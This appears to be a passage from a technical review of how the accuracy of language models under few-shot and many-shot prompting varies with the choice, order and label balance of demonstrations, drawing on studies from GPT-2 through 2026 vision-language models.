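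CB is also noisy because its validation set has only 56 questions, so each one is worth 1.8 points. Its zero-shot scores of 44.6% and 30.4% correspond to 25 and 17 correct answers. If switching prompts randomly changed whether the model got 30% of the questions right, the standard deviation would be about 5 points even if no prompt were better than another. CB has the largest spread of any classification task in the table, so it raises the averages.

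Some of the low standard deviations come from models that performed near chance. On RTE, a task with two labels, the small GPT-3 had standard deviations of 2.9, 1.4 and 1.9, with average accuracies of 50%, 44% and 49%. A model that gives every query the same label scores about 50% on a balanced two-label test whatever the prompt contains, so its accuracy barely changes. On SST-2, the same model's standard deviation fell from 10.2 to 4.3 between four and eight demonstrations, which counts as a gain in stability in the tally above, but its average accuracy also fell, from 59% to 54%.

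The same effect may hide instability at one shot. If a model mostly repeats the only label it has seen, every one-shot prompt scores near chance and the spread is small. With four demonstrations, some prompts work and others don't, so the spread grows. This could explain part of the rise in spread from one to four demonstrations for the small model, which averaged 24% on TREC and 26% on DBPedia with one. It can't explain much of the rise on DBPedia for the 175-billion-parameter model, which already averaged 79% with one demonstration.

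### Up to 24 orders on GPT-2

Lu and colleagues varied only the order of the demonstrations. Their basic experiment took four SST-2 reviews with balanced labels and ran all 24 orders on eight models, from a 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A model could be nearly perfect with one order and no better than guessing with another. Larger models sometimes did better, but their accuracy still depended on the order.

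The two groups' figures are reasonably close where they overlap. With four SST-2 demonstrations, GPT-2 XL averaged 66.8% (standard deviation 10.8 points) in Lu and colleagues' main results and 64.9% (standard deviation 8.4 points) in Zhao and colleagues' appendix. Lu and colleagues ran each of their five demonstration sets in 24 orders rather than one.

To test whether more demonstrations would help, Lu and colleagues raised the shot count on GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion parameters) and GPT-2 XL. Eight demonstrations can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so they sampled at most 24 orders at each shot count instead of running them all. They mention up to 64! possible orders in a footnote, which implies prompts with as many as 64 demonstrations. That is about the most GPT-2 could fit, because 64 reviews at an average of 12.4 tokens take up nearly 800 of the 1,024 tokens in its context window, before counting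 labels, template and query.

Lu and colleagues found that average accuracy rose as they added demonstrations. The spread in accuracy between different orders of the demonstrations stayed high even in prompts with many demonstrations, and they observed that it "can even increase". They concluded that order sensitivity is "likely to be a fundamental issue" of few-shot prompting, whatever the number of demonstrations.

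The cap of 24 orders still allows a reasonable estimate of the standard deviation. With 24 runs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate, much narrower than with five. But the cap understates the gap between the best and worst orders, because a sample of 24 from the 40,320 possible orders of eight demonstrations will almost certainly miss the extremes. The estimates are weakest at the smallest shot counts, since two demonstrations have only two orders and three have only six.

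The conclusion may still turn out to be right, but the experiment couldn't establish it, because it tested only two versions of GPT-2, the larger with 1.5 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues also don't describe repeating the sweep with other demonstration sets, and the best order and the size of the spread can both depend on the set. For GPT-3 175B they could afford only one or two sets in 12 orders, so they had the least evidence for the model most like those people use now.

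Their comparison between models holds up better. They ranked the 24 orders of the same four reviews by accuracy on each model and found little agreement between the rankings. The rank correlation between GPT-3 2.7B and GPT-3 175B was only 0.05. One order scored 88.7% on GPT-2 XL and 51.6% on GPT-2 Large. An evaluator therefore couldn't find a good order on a cheap model and reuse it on an expensive one, and the spread measured on one model may be little help in predicting which prompts will fail on another.

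### Later models and longer prompts

The versions of GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) in these experiments were plain text predictors, without the instruction training that chat models now receive. In *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found similar instability in Meta's newly released LLaMA models. With random sets of four demonstrations, the accuracy of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA had a standard deviation of 14.2 points on TREC and 5.0 on AGNews.

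This confirms that four-shot prompts remained unstable, but it doesn't show the effect of adding demonstrations, because the shot count stayed at four. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues removed demonstrations from a prompt one at a time. Accuracy fluctuated, and GPT-3 sometimes did best with only a few left. This describes how one prompt's accuracy changes with its length, whereas stability depends on how much accuracy varies among different prompts of the same length.

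Task and model size also affect how much accuracy varies. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) compared five random demonstration sets on two small versions of GPT-3 and found large spreads on AGNews and TREC but much smaller ones on two-label review tasks. It predicted that the largest GPT-3 would be steadier still. At four shots, Zhao and colleagues' results match this prediction for film reviews, where the spread was 3.3 points for the 175-billion-parameter model and 10.2 for the 2.7-billion-parameter one. Across all six classification tasks, however, the average spread was 9.8 points for the large model and 9.4 for the small one.

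*Structured Prompting* (2022) provided the clearest early evidence that longer prompts can be more stable. It tested a method for scaling up to 1,000 demonstrations, which reduced the spread on text classification and on tasks with free-form answers. Ordinary prompts were already stable enough with 13-billion-parameter models at the largest shot count. Spreads have also fallen since 2021. The newer models that Li and colleagues tested had an average selection sensitivity of about 2 points, although their datasets and prompts differ too much from Zhao and colleagues' for a strict comparison.

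### Demonstrations with random labels

Zhao and colleagues drew demonstrations at random without balancing the labels, which probably inflated the spread on classification tasks in the 2021 table. Four reviews drawn at random from an equal mix of positive and negative reviews contain two of each only three times in eight. The standard deviation of the share of positive reviews is 25 percentage points with four demonstrations, 18 with eight and 12.5 with sixteen, so the mix of labels still varied considerably in their longest prompts.

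DBPedia is a more extreme case. With 14 equally common topics, eight random demonstrations cover about six topics on average, and sixteen cover about ten. The instructions in the prompt listed all 14, but even the longest prompts in the sweep had no demonstration for about four of them. A high spread at sixteen demonstrations is therefore weak evidence about prompts with several examples of every topic.

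An evaluator can remove this source of variation by choosing the same number of demonstrations for each label. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, does this whenever possible. It uses up to 32 demonstrations and draws ten fixed sets at each shot count instead of five. Its standard deviations still include some decoding noise because it scores one sampled answer per query.

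Balancing the labels would probably not have made accuracy stable in 2021. Lu and colleagues' basic experiment used two positive and two negative reviews, and reordering them could still drop a model from nearly perfect accuracy to chance.

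## Why extra examples do not average out: label and position biases

Zhao and colleagues traced much of GPT-3's instability to three biases, whose effects don't cancel out as independent errors would. The model overpredicts labels that appear often in the prompt (majority label bias), labels that appear near its end (recency bias), and words that were common in its training text (common token bias).

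### The three biases in GPT-3

Majority label bias is the easiest to see. With four film reviews in the prompt and a test set split evenly between positive and negative, GPT-3 2.7B heavily overpredicted whichever label had more demonstrations. Similarly, on the fact-completion task LAMA, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although only 24.7% of the correct answers did. Zhao and colleagues also blame this bias for cases where one demonstration gave lower accuracy than none, because the model often repeated the only label it had seen.

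Recency bias can be stronger than the bias toward the majority label. Given two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the model mostly answered "Negative" even though the labels were balanced. With three positive reviews followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative. On LAMA, the model overused the answers from the first two demonstrations by about 8 percentage points each, the answer from the third by 14, and the answer from the fourth by 16.

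Common token bias doesn't depend on the demonstrations. DBPedia's 14 topics are equally common, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 label names, a name's frequency on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often the model predicted it in zero-shot prompts.

### One shift for every query

These biases reduce accuracy so much because they push the predictions for every query in the same direction. For a two-label task, the log-odds of "Positive" against "Negative" are roughly the sum of the evidence in the query and a bias that depends on the prompt. The model answers "Positive" when the sum is above zero. For one film-review prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 labelled many negative reviews as positive, but would have reached 94% accuracy if it had answered "Positive" only when that label's probability was above 0.68. That threshold corresponds to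 a bias toward "Positive" of about 0.75 in log-odds.

Suppose that in a hypothetical test, the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1.5 for positive reviews and −1.5 for negative ones.

| Bias towards "Positive" (log-odds) | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 84% | 91% |
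| 1 | 99% | 69% | 84% |
| 2 | 100% | 31% | 65% |

A small bias toward one label lowers accuracy only slightly, because the gain on that label nearly makes up for the loss on the other, but a large bias lowers it a lot. Testing on more queries wouldn't help, since the bias would shift the predictions on those too.

The table also shows how a constant bias can increase the spread between prompts. Suppose two prompts with different demonstrations shift the log-odds by 0.25 in opposite directions. With no other bias, both score 92.7%. If common token bias adds 1.0 to each, the totals are 0.75 and 1.25, and the prompts score 88% and 80%. The added bias moves both prompts to a steeper part of the curve, where the same difference in log-odds changes accuracy by eight points.

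### Which biases should fade as prompts grow

The predictions here are inferences from the biases, not results that Zhao and colleagues measured.

Majority label bias should fade if the evaluator draws demonstrations at random from a balanced pool. The standard deviation of the share of positive labels is then 0.5/√k, so it falls from 25 percentage points at k = 4 to 6 at 64 and 1.6 at 1,000. He, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning*, derived how an ideal Bayesian learner would respond to this mix in a simplified two-label task. It adds

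ln( (n₊ + 1) / (n₋ + 1) )

to the log-odds of "Positive", where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative demonstrations. Three positives and one negative add 0.69. An equally typical imbalance at k = 64, 36 to 28, adds only 0.24. In the invented test above, the cost would fall from about 4.5 points of accuracy to 0.6.

The ideal learner is right to use the demonstrations' label mix, because doing so improves accuracy when the queries have the same mix. Using it hurts only when the prompt's mix differs from the test set's, as a small random sample's often does.

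But adding examples reduces only the random imbalance in labels, while the model still responds to whatever imbalance remains. He and colleagues put 50 film reviews in each prompt for Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, two older open models, and varied the share of positive ones. A larger share raised accuracy on positive queries and lowered it on negative ones. With a pool that is 80% positive, scores would therefore get steadier as the prompt grew, but the bias would settle at about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of the 4:1 ratio of positive to negative examples) instead of disappearing.

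Recency bias need not fade as demonstrations are added, because the last label is as random in a long prompt as in a short one. Suppose each demonstration has half as much influence as the one after it. The weighted share of positive labels then has a standard deviation of 31 points at k = 4 and 29 at k = 64, so adding 60 demonstrations barely reduces it. In general, if each demonstration has λ times as much influence as the next, the weighted share in a long prompt varies as much as an equal-weight average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) demonstrations. That is 3 for λ = 0.5 and 19 for λ = 0.9. Recency bias would fade if the model gave most weight to, say, the last tenth of the prompt, since that tenth would contain more demonstrations as the prompt grew. Whether it fades therefore depends on how quickly the influence of earlier demonstrations decays, which can't be determined from Zhao and colleagues'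 four-shot tests.

Common token bias is the same for every demonstration set, so it adds no variance by itself. Extra demonstrations reduce its effect only if their evidence outweighs it.

### Tests on newer models

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether position effects fade. It tested two ordinary models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, and three diffusion models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. In one set of prompts, the labels alternated, starting with the positive one, so prompts with an odd number of demonstrations ended on a positive label and those with an even number ended on a negative one. With the labels "true" and "false" and 10 to 30 demonstrations, Llama 3 answered "true" for 79–91% of queries at even shot counts and 28–44% at odd ones. A single extra demonstration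 could still change a large share of the answers, which would not happen if the model averaged over the demonstrations.

However, adding a "true" demonstration at the end made "true" less common, the opposite of what recency and majority label bias predict. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a possible reason in three models with three to four billion parameters. About two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, steer the models away from the most recent label. When Gao and Gao disabled these heads, the models became biased towards that label. Recency bias in these models is therefore the net result of two opposing effects, and the correction might sometimes be too strong. He et al. produced a similar reversal by training a small model only on prompts with exactly equal numbers of each label. Given only positive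 labels, it predicted negative, which would make the labels more balanced. Applying either explanation to Llama 3 is a guess.

Guo and Yuan also found that balanced prompts don't prevent a model from giving nearly every query the same label. With eight alternating demonstrations, Llama 3 did this on 13 of 18 pairs of label words and Qwen3.5 on 7 of 20. Adding demonstrations helped only in some cases. With the labels "safe" and "unsafe", Llama 3 slowly recovered as the prompt grew, while Qwen3.5 answered "unsafe" at least 97% of the time at every shot count from four up. Word frequency predicted the favoured label in only 7 of 14 cases where one word was much more common, whereas the model's zero-shot preference predicted it in 33 of 45. The bias towards certain label words therefore persists in newer models, but word frequency alone doesn't seem to explain it.

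Guo and Yuan's figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. Many of their label pairs had nothing to do with the task, such as "wet" and "dry" for film reviews. Even with "positive" and "negative", Llama 3 scored about 50% on film reviews in the alternating prompts, whereas GPT-3 175B averaged 94% with four demonstrations in 2021. Llama 3's low score suggests a problem with the template. They mention that an earlier version, with one extra space after "Answer:", changed the direction of the bias.

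An extreme label majority still strongly biases small models. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, eight demonstrations with the same label. Accuracy on queries with the other label was at most 12%, compared with 51–86% for balanced prompts. Doubling the prompt to 16 demonstrations left the one-billion-parameter Pythia at 0%. One demonstration with the missing label raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last but had no effect when it came first. Liu presents this as a simple defence, but the test scored only queries with the missing label, so a model that always gave that label would also score 100%. Eight random draws from a balanced pool all share a label in only one of 128 prompts on average, so same-label prompts are mainly a risk for systems that pick demonstrations by their similarity to the query.

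Larger models show these biases too, at least those from 2024. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a fixed number of labelled medical images and varied the share of positive labels. The models' rate of positive diagnoses rose almost linearly with that share. In *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, accuracy was up to 71 points higher when the last demonstration had the same answer as the query, though this largest gap comes from a subset of only 69 problems. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that majority label bias with four film reviews was weaker in larger models and in instruction-trained models. None of these tests covers a frontier model from 2026, and small open models may be a poor guide to those models.

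Position matters partly because the model reads from left to right, so it processes the first demonstration without access to the others, while the last one can draw on everything before it. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, compared left-to-right models with Google's Flan family, which reads the whole prompt in both directions. For each query of a five-label review task, they put ten demonstrations in 20 random orders and took a majority vote over the orders. Of the queries that Llama 2 13B got right by vote, it got 58.4% wrong in at least one order. The figure for Flan-T5-XXL was 6.7%, but its accuracy was 36%, and a model that mostly repeats one label would also rarely change its answer between orders. Flan-UL2 is a better comparison, with 10.1% and an accuracy of 55%, above Llama's 48%. The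 two families also differ in training, so reading direction may not explain the whole gap.

### Contextual calibration

If a prompt shifts every query by about the same amount, an evaluator can estimate the shift and remove it. Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, needs no labelled data:

1. Keep the prompt's template, demonstrations and order, but replace the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A".
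2. Record the probability of each label, rescaled so that they add up to one.
3. For each real query, divide each label's probability by the probability from step 2.
4. Answer with the label that has the largest result.

They averaged step 2 over three empty inputs: "N/A", a mask marker and a blank string.

In the paper's example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive after one negative and one positive review. Suppose it then gives a real review a 58% probability of being positive. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, this moves the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

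Calibration often made accuracy both higher and steadier. On AGNews with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and four demonstrations, average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across five demonstration sets fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. That is one of the best results. Across the 12 classification combinations in the same table, the average standard deviation changed as follows:

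| | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 5.9 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| With calibration | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Calibration removed most of the peak in spread at four demonstrations, which suggests that the peak came largely from shifts in the threshold. At eight demonstrations, it barely reduced the spread on average and increased it in 5 of the 12 combinations. On TREC with the largest model, the spread rose from 4.0 to 6.5 points, although average accuracy also rose by 21 points. Adding demonstrations over this range didn't reduce the calibrated spread either, so the remaining variation didn't average out.

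Lu and colleagues replied that calibration doesn't solve order sensitivity. They tested it with GPT-2 XL on two-shot film-review prompts in every possible order and found that it greatly improved accuracy, but "the variance remains high". The two results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues measured the spread between demonstration sets, mostly on larger models, while Lu and colleagues measured the spread between orders on one small model with very short prompts.

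Lu and colleagues nevertheless saw the same main symptom, as most of their failing orders produced very lopsided predictions. To find orders with more balanced predictions, they had the model generate unlabelled test inputs, then kept the 4 orders out of 24 whose predicted labels on those inputs were most evenly spread. For GPT-2 XL on film reviews with four demonstrations, this raised average accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8% and cut the standard deviation from 10.8 points to 3.9.

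The weak point of contextual calibration may be its use of an empty input, "N/A", to estimate the bias. Guo and Yuan tried the method on 45 cases in which a model gave nearly every query the same label after eight demonstrations, and it restored a reasonable balance in 16. Subtracting the average log-odds over the whole batch of test queries restored balance in all 45 and accuracy in 36. So the bias was mostly a single shift, as Zhao and colleagues thought, but "N/A" was a poor way to measure it. However, the batch method forces the answers towards an even split, which is wrong if nine in ten queries really have the same label.

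Contextual calibration can also fail as prompts get longer. On film reviews, it kept the predictions of one of the diffusion models near balance up to 16 demonstrations, but by 24 the model was answering "positive" every time.

The method has practical limits too. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it uses only the first token of each label, so it treats "Abbreviation" as "Ab". *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that a system that picks new demonstrations for every query must also repeat the empty-input runs each time, which adds computation. The method also needs label probabilities. Xu and colleagues did not have them, so they had to read the labels from the models' written answers.

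## Hundreds of examples on classification tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested up to 16 demonstrations in 2021, and Lu and colleagues up to about 64. By 2024, models could accept tens of thousands of tokens or more, so researchers could put hundreds or thousands of labelled examples in one prompt. On classification tasks, answers became steadier. Reordering a long prompt changes fewer answers than reordering a short one, and carefully selecting examples has less advantage over choosing them at random. But few of the studies measured the spread between prompts directly, and much of the added steadiness may come from higher accuracy.

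### Reshuffling 1,000 demonstrations

The most direct evidence is in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Tel Aviv University. They tested Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and three versions of Llama 2, all with about seven billion parameters. The five classification datasets had between 6 and 151 labels. Three of them (NLU, Banking-77 and Clinic-150) contain short requests whose intent the model must name, such as "card not working". The software allowed only valid labels as answers.

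Across the datasets, reshuffling 1,000 demonstrations produced less than half the flip rate of reshuffling 10. This fits *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, which found low sensitivity to demonstration order on classification tasks.

Rising accuracy might explain this result, but overlap between demonstration sets can't, because a reshuffled prompt always contains the same examples. The Llama 2 version with an 80,000-token window gained 36.8 points on average between 10 and 1,000 demonstrations. Its best accuracy averaged about 86% over the five datasets, and by 1,000 demonstrations it had reached at least 95% of its best on each. Its average error rate must therefore have fallen from about 50–55% to 14–18%, a three- to fourfold drop. A drop that large would usually reduce flips substantially through the ceiling effect alone, even if the model had become no less sensitive to order.

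Flip rates after accuracy has levelled off would be a better test. On TREC, the 80,000-token model was within 5% of its best accuracy by 75 demonstrations. If its flip rate kept falling between 75 and 1,000 demonstrations, higher accuracy could explain little of the drop.

### Sorted prompts get worse

The same researchers also tried a deliberately bad order, with all the examples of each label grouped together. This made little difference in short prompts, since ten examples drawn from 151 labels rarely share a label. With 1,169 demonstrations on Clinic-150, each label had nearly eight examples in a row, and grouping lowered the accuracy of the 32,000-token Llama 2 by 25.7 points, from about 84% to 59%.

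As the prompt grew, the typical gap between two orders shrank, but the gap between a random order and the label-sorted one widened. Which gap matters depends on where the order comes from. A random shuffle of 1,169 examples has essentially no chance of sorting them by label. But some datasets are stored label by label, and pasting such a file straight into a prompt produces the bad order every time.

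A further experiment suggests why random orders become interchangeable. The researchers divided 500 Banking-77 demonstrations into blocks of 50 and let each block attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The query could still attend to everything. Accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 80.0% when each demonstration could attend to everything before it. It fell to 18.7% when each block could attend only to itself.

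They concluded that the model mostly looks up useful demonstrations when it reaches the query, and that each demonstration needs only a modest amount of nearby context. That would explain both results. After a random shuffle, almost every demonstration has neighbours with different labels, so one shuffle is about as good as another. In a sorted prompt, most neighbours have the same label, which makes all the demonstrations less useful. The two long-context versions of Llama 2 were also good at retrieval, giving the right label 98–99% of the time when the query and its answer were among 250 demonstrations.

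Recency bias may add to the damage, because a sorted prompt ends with a run of examples with the same label. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongICLBench*, tested 15 models on datasets with 28 to 174 labels, using one to five examples of each label in the prompt. They found a bias towards labels that came later in the prompt, and the position of the examples strongly affected accuracy in some models.

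### Random examples against chosen ones

It is harder to tell whether the choice of demonstrations also matters less in long prompts. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* drew ten random sets at each shot count, but its tables give only their average accuracy, not the spread between sets. Its main evidence on selection compares random examples with retrieved ones, which a search formula picks for each query because they share words with it.

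On Banking-77, retrieval beat random selection by 51.5 points with one demonstration and by 4.9 points with 1,500. With the longest prompts, random selection scored at most 5 points below retrieval on every classification dataset, and 1.8 points below on TREC with 2,000 demonstrations. Reshuffling the retrieved examples three times made no significant difference on any dataset.

With one demonstration, retrieval far outperformed random selection because a random example almost always has the wrong intent out of 77. The example that shares the most words with the query often has the same intent, so the model can do well by copying its label. With 1,500 random examples, there are about 19 per intent, and the prompt probably already contains something close to the query. Random sets then scored about 88%, so no selection method could gain more than 12 points. Retrieval also became partly random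 in long prompts, because the researchers filled the remaining places with random examples once no more training examples shared words with the query.

Long prompts are steadier on these datasets probably in large part because they include more of the labels. If all 77 intents in Banking-77 were equally common, a random set of 10 examples would leave out at least 67 of them, a set of 100 would leave out about 21, and a set of 500 would usually include them all. The possible answers shown to the model therefore vary much more between short prompts than between long ones. When the researchers removed half the labels from Banking-77 and Clinic-150, the 80,000-token Llama 2 needed fewer examples to get within 5% of its best accuracy, although halving the labels didn't help on NLU or on TREC with 50 question types.

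If more demonstrations stabilize accuracy mainly by covering more of the labels, the number needed should depend on how many labels the task has. A handful of demonstrations already covers both labels in film review classification, so results on Banking-77, which has 77 labels, are weak evidence that accuracy would vary less with a thousand film reviews than with fifty.

Overlap between the random demonstration sets had only a small effect in this study. The training sets for Banking-77, NLU and Clinic-150 contain between 10,000 and 19,000 examples, so by the formula for drawing without replacement, overlap would reduce the spread by 5–9% in the longest prompts. The reduction would be 20% for TREC, which has a smaller training set. Simple averaging predicts that the spread falls fourteenfold between 10 and 2,000 demonstrations, and overlap could explain very little of a fall that size.

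### Selection methods at 64 demonstrations

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, from KAIST and Google DeepMind, covered more tasks and larger models. It compared random selection of examples with four other methods on 18 datasets, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. One method chose examples similar to the query, another chose examples as different as possible from one another, a third chose only hard examples, and the fourth arranged examples from easy to hard.

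With 64 demonstrations, these methods beat random selection by a statistically significant margin in 18 of 216 comparisons, or 8%. No method won more than 13% of its comparisons. The researchers concluded that models with long context windows are insensitive to the selection method when the prompt contains many demonstrations.

That conclusion is weaker for classification. The 18 wins split as follows:

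| Task | Significant wins over random selection | Runs per set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 of 72 | 3 |
| Summarization | 0 of 36 | 3 |
| Reasoning | 3 of 48 | 10 |
| Classification | 13 of 60 | 10 |

Chance alone would produce at most about three wins in 60 tests at the 5% level, so the 13 wins indicate a real effect. Selecting for diversity won 6 of its 15 classification comparisons. The counts for translation and summarization are low partly because each method had only three runs, which means two averages must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations to reach significance, compared with 0.9 for ten runs.

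The gains from selection were mostly small, however. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the four methods on each classification dataset beat random selection by 2 points or less on four datasets and by 4.8 points on the fifth, where the task is to identify how two people in a dialogue are related. Three newer selection methods scored within half a point of random selection on average.

To explain these results, the researchers measured how much of the data the demonstrations covered. They converted every example to an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar texts have embeddings that are close together. They compared the volume of the smallest convex region containing the demonstrations' embeddings with the volume of the equivalent region for the whole dataset. In almost all the datasets, 64 examples covered more than 80% of the volume.

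This measure probably overstates how well 64 examples represent a dataset. That many examples can't cover all 77 Banking77 intents, and they must leave out at least 110 of the 174 labels in Discovery, another of the five classification datasets. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, and 64 points enclose no volume in a space with more than 63. The calculation must therefore have used a compressed version of the embeddings, in which coverage is easier to achieve.

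The example pools were also small. The pool for Banking77 had 385 examples, so two random sets of 64 would share about 11, which reduces the spread between them by about 9% compared with an unlimited pool. The reasoning datasets had only 100 to 150 examples each, so two sets of 64 would share between 27 and 41, which reduces the spread by 24–40%. Some of the apparent insensitivity on reasoning tasks may therefore come from this overlap.

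The paper compared three ways of ordering the examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average classification accuracy was 53.9% with the examples in random order, 53.4% with those most similar to the query first, and 53.9% with the most similar last. The researchers concluded that order doesn't affect performance. But the averages could be this close even if individual random orders scored very differently. For example, if half of them scored 44% and half 64%, their average would still be 54%.

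The standard deviations reported with those averages are better evidence of stability. On classification, they range from 0.5 to 1.0 points over repeated runs, which is low, especially since Gemini ran at its default settings and the figures probably include some decoding noise. But the paper doesn't report standard deviations for short prompts, so these results don't show that adding demonstrations reduced the variance.

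### The spread that remains at 5,000 demonstrations

Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, went further on Banking77, giving the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B between 1 and 70 examples of each intent, or 77 to 5,390 demonstrations in total. The largest prompts filled the model's 128,000-token window. Average accuracy levelled off just above 80%, at 50 to 70 examples per intent. They ran the test ten times at each shot count, and accuracy varied by 2–3% between runs. They concluded that many-shot prompting "remains sensitive to demonstration ordering".

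According to an appendix, the repeats changed both the selection and the order of examples, so order may not be the only cause of the 2–3% spread. The standard deviations in the 2021 GPT-3 table also combine both effects. If the examples came from the usual training set of about 10,000, two of the largest prompts would also share more than half their examples. Someone who drew from a different pool could then expect a spread up to about 1.5 times as large.

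It also matters whether "2–3%" is a standard deviation or the gap between the best and worst of ten runs. If it is a standard deviation, these prompts were no steadier than the much shorter ones in *Order Matters*, whose average selection sensitivity was 2.25 points. If it is the gap, the standard deviation is only about 0.6 to 1.0 points. In a test of 500 queries, the number LongICLBench uses, random changes in correctness on 4–10% of the queries would produce that much variation even if no prompt were better than another.

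In either case, two prompts built the same way can still score a point or more apart even with thousands of demonstrations, which is enough to reverse a close comparison between models. Upasani and colleagues recommend averaging over several random orders of the demonstrations, which gave more stable results.

### Sixteen demonstrations on 2026 models

The newest models with repeated measurements are in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026), and some are far less steady. Given an image, the model must count an animal's legs, name its colour, name the shape of a traffic sign, tell which way an object is facing, or describe where one object is relative to another. In the hardest version, many images contradict what the model would expect, such as one of a peacock with three legs. The researchers used their ten fixed, label-balanced sets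 at each of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 shots.

The table shows the average accuracy (%) of three models of about 30 billion parameters on the hardest version, with 16 demonstrations. The brackets show the standard deviation across the ten sets, in percentage points.

| Task | Qwen3-VL 32B | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 53.7 (14.6) | 46.6 (18.4) | 76.4 (15.8) |
| Colour | 92.3 (6.5) | 92.2 (8.9) | 93.9 (5.5) |
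| Shape | 97.3 (2.0) | 98.9 (2.2) | 99.9 (0.3) |
| Direction | 84.2 (8.5) | 72.8 (23.3) | 87.8 (8.5) |
| Spatial relation | 72.2 (4.9) | 78.2 (11.3) | 73.4 (9.4) |

These spreads are several times larger than those for text. Demonstrations raised Gemma 4's average accuracy on counting by 34 points, but the standard deviation was 15.8 points, so two people who each chose their own 16 examples would still get scores about 18 points apart on average. Imbalanced labels can't be the main cause, because the researchers controlled for them.

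Decoding noise contributes only a little. If the noise is independent across queries, it can add at most about 3.5 points to the standard deviation on a 200-question test. Nor does the small size of the tests explain the spread. When the researchers expanded each task to about 400 images and retested Qwen3-VL 32B, the standard deviation fell slightly on counting, from 14.6 to 12.1, and rose on the other four tasks. (The added images were all of the kind that contradicts expectations, so the two versions aren't strictly comparable.)

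The table shows the effect of the ceiling on accuracy. The spread is smallest on shape, where all three models score above 97%, and generally largest on the tasks with the lowest accuracy. An evaluator who tested only traffic signs might conclude that 16 demonstrations are enough for stable scores.

Smaller models can fail completely with some sets of demonstrations. On an easier version of the shape task, Qwen3.5 4B scored 100% with no demonstrations but averaged 49.8% with 16, with a standard deviation of 47.2 points. With a standard deviation that large, the model must have scored near 100% with about half the sets and near zero with the rest. The researchers suggest that long contexts may be one cause of the declines in smaller models, because 16 or 32 demonstrations with images can exceed 100,000 tokens. The scoring may also have contributed, since it counted any answer without curly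 brackets as wrong.

These results don't show whether the spread shrinks with more demonstrations, because the paper gives standard deviations only at 16 shots, which is also far fewer than hundreds. But they give reason to doubt that newer models are steady by default, at least when the examples include images.

### Which models the evidence covers

All the measurements with hundreds or thousands of text demonstrations come from models released by the end of 2024. Upasani and colleagues published in 2026 but tested Llama 3.1 and 3.3. The Google DeepMind comparison used Gemini 1.5, and the flip rates come from models with about seven billion parameters. The image study includes models from 2026 but uses at most 32 demonstrations.

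There is also very little evidence on stability in the largest models of the time. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B with 50 to 3,000 Clinic-150 examples. Accuracy stopped rising fairly early, but the number of invalid labels kept falling with more examples. To save money, the researchers ran each shot count only once, so the results don't show how much accuracy varies between prompts.

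## Worked reasoning examples and the effect of order

For tasks that take several steps, such as maths problems, evaluators often use chain-of-thought demonstrations, which include the working as well as the question and answer. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023) found that GPT-3's accuracy fluctuated when the same worked examples appeared in a different order. The survey *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (2023) reported that most of the gain in accuracy came from the first two demonstrations, and that having too few could increase variance by making the model depend on a single example.

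That suggests longer prompts should be steadier, but *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung et al., ICML 2026) reports that on reasoning tasks, the spread in accuracy between orders grows with the number of demonstrations. The paper's results show that order matters, but they are much weaker evidence that it matters more in longer prompts.

### Five orders of the same worked solutions

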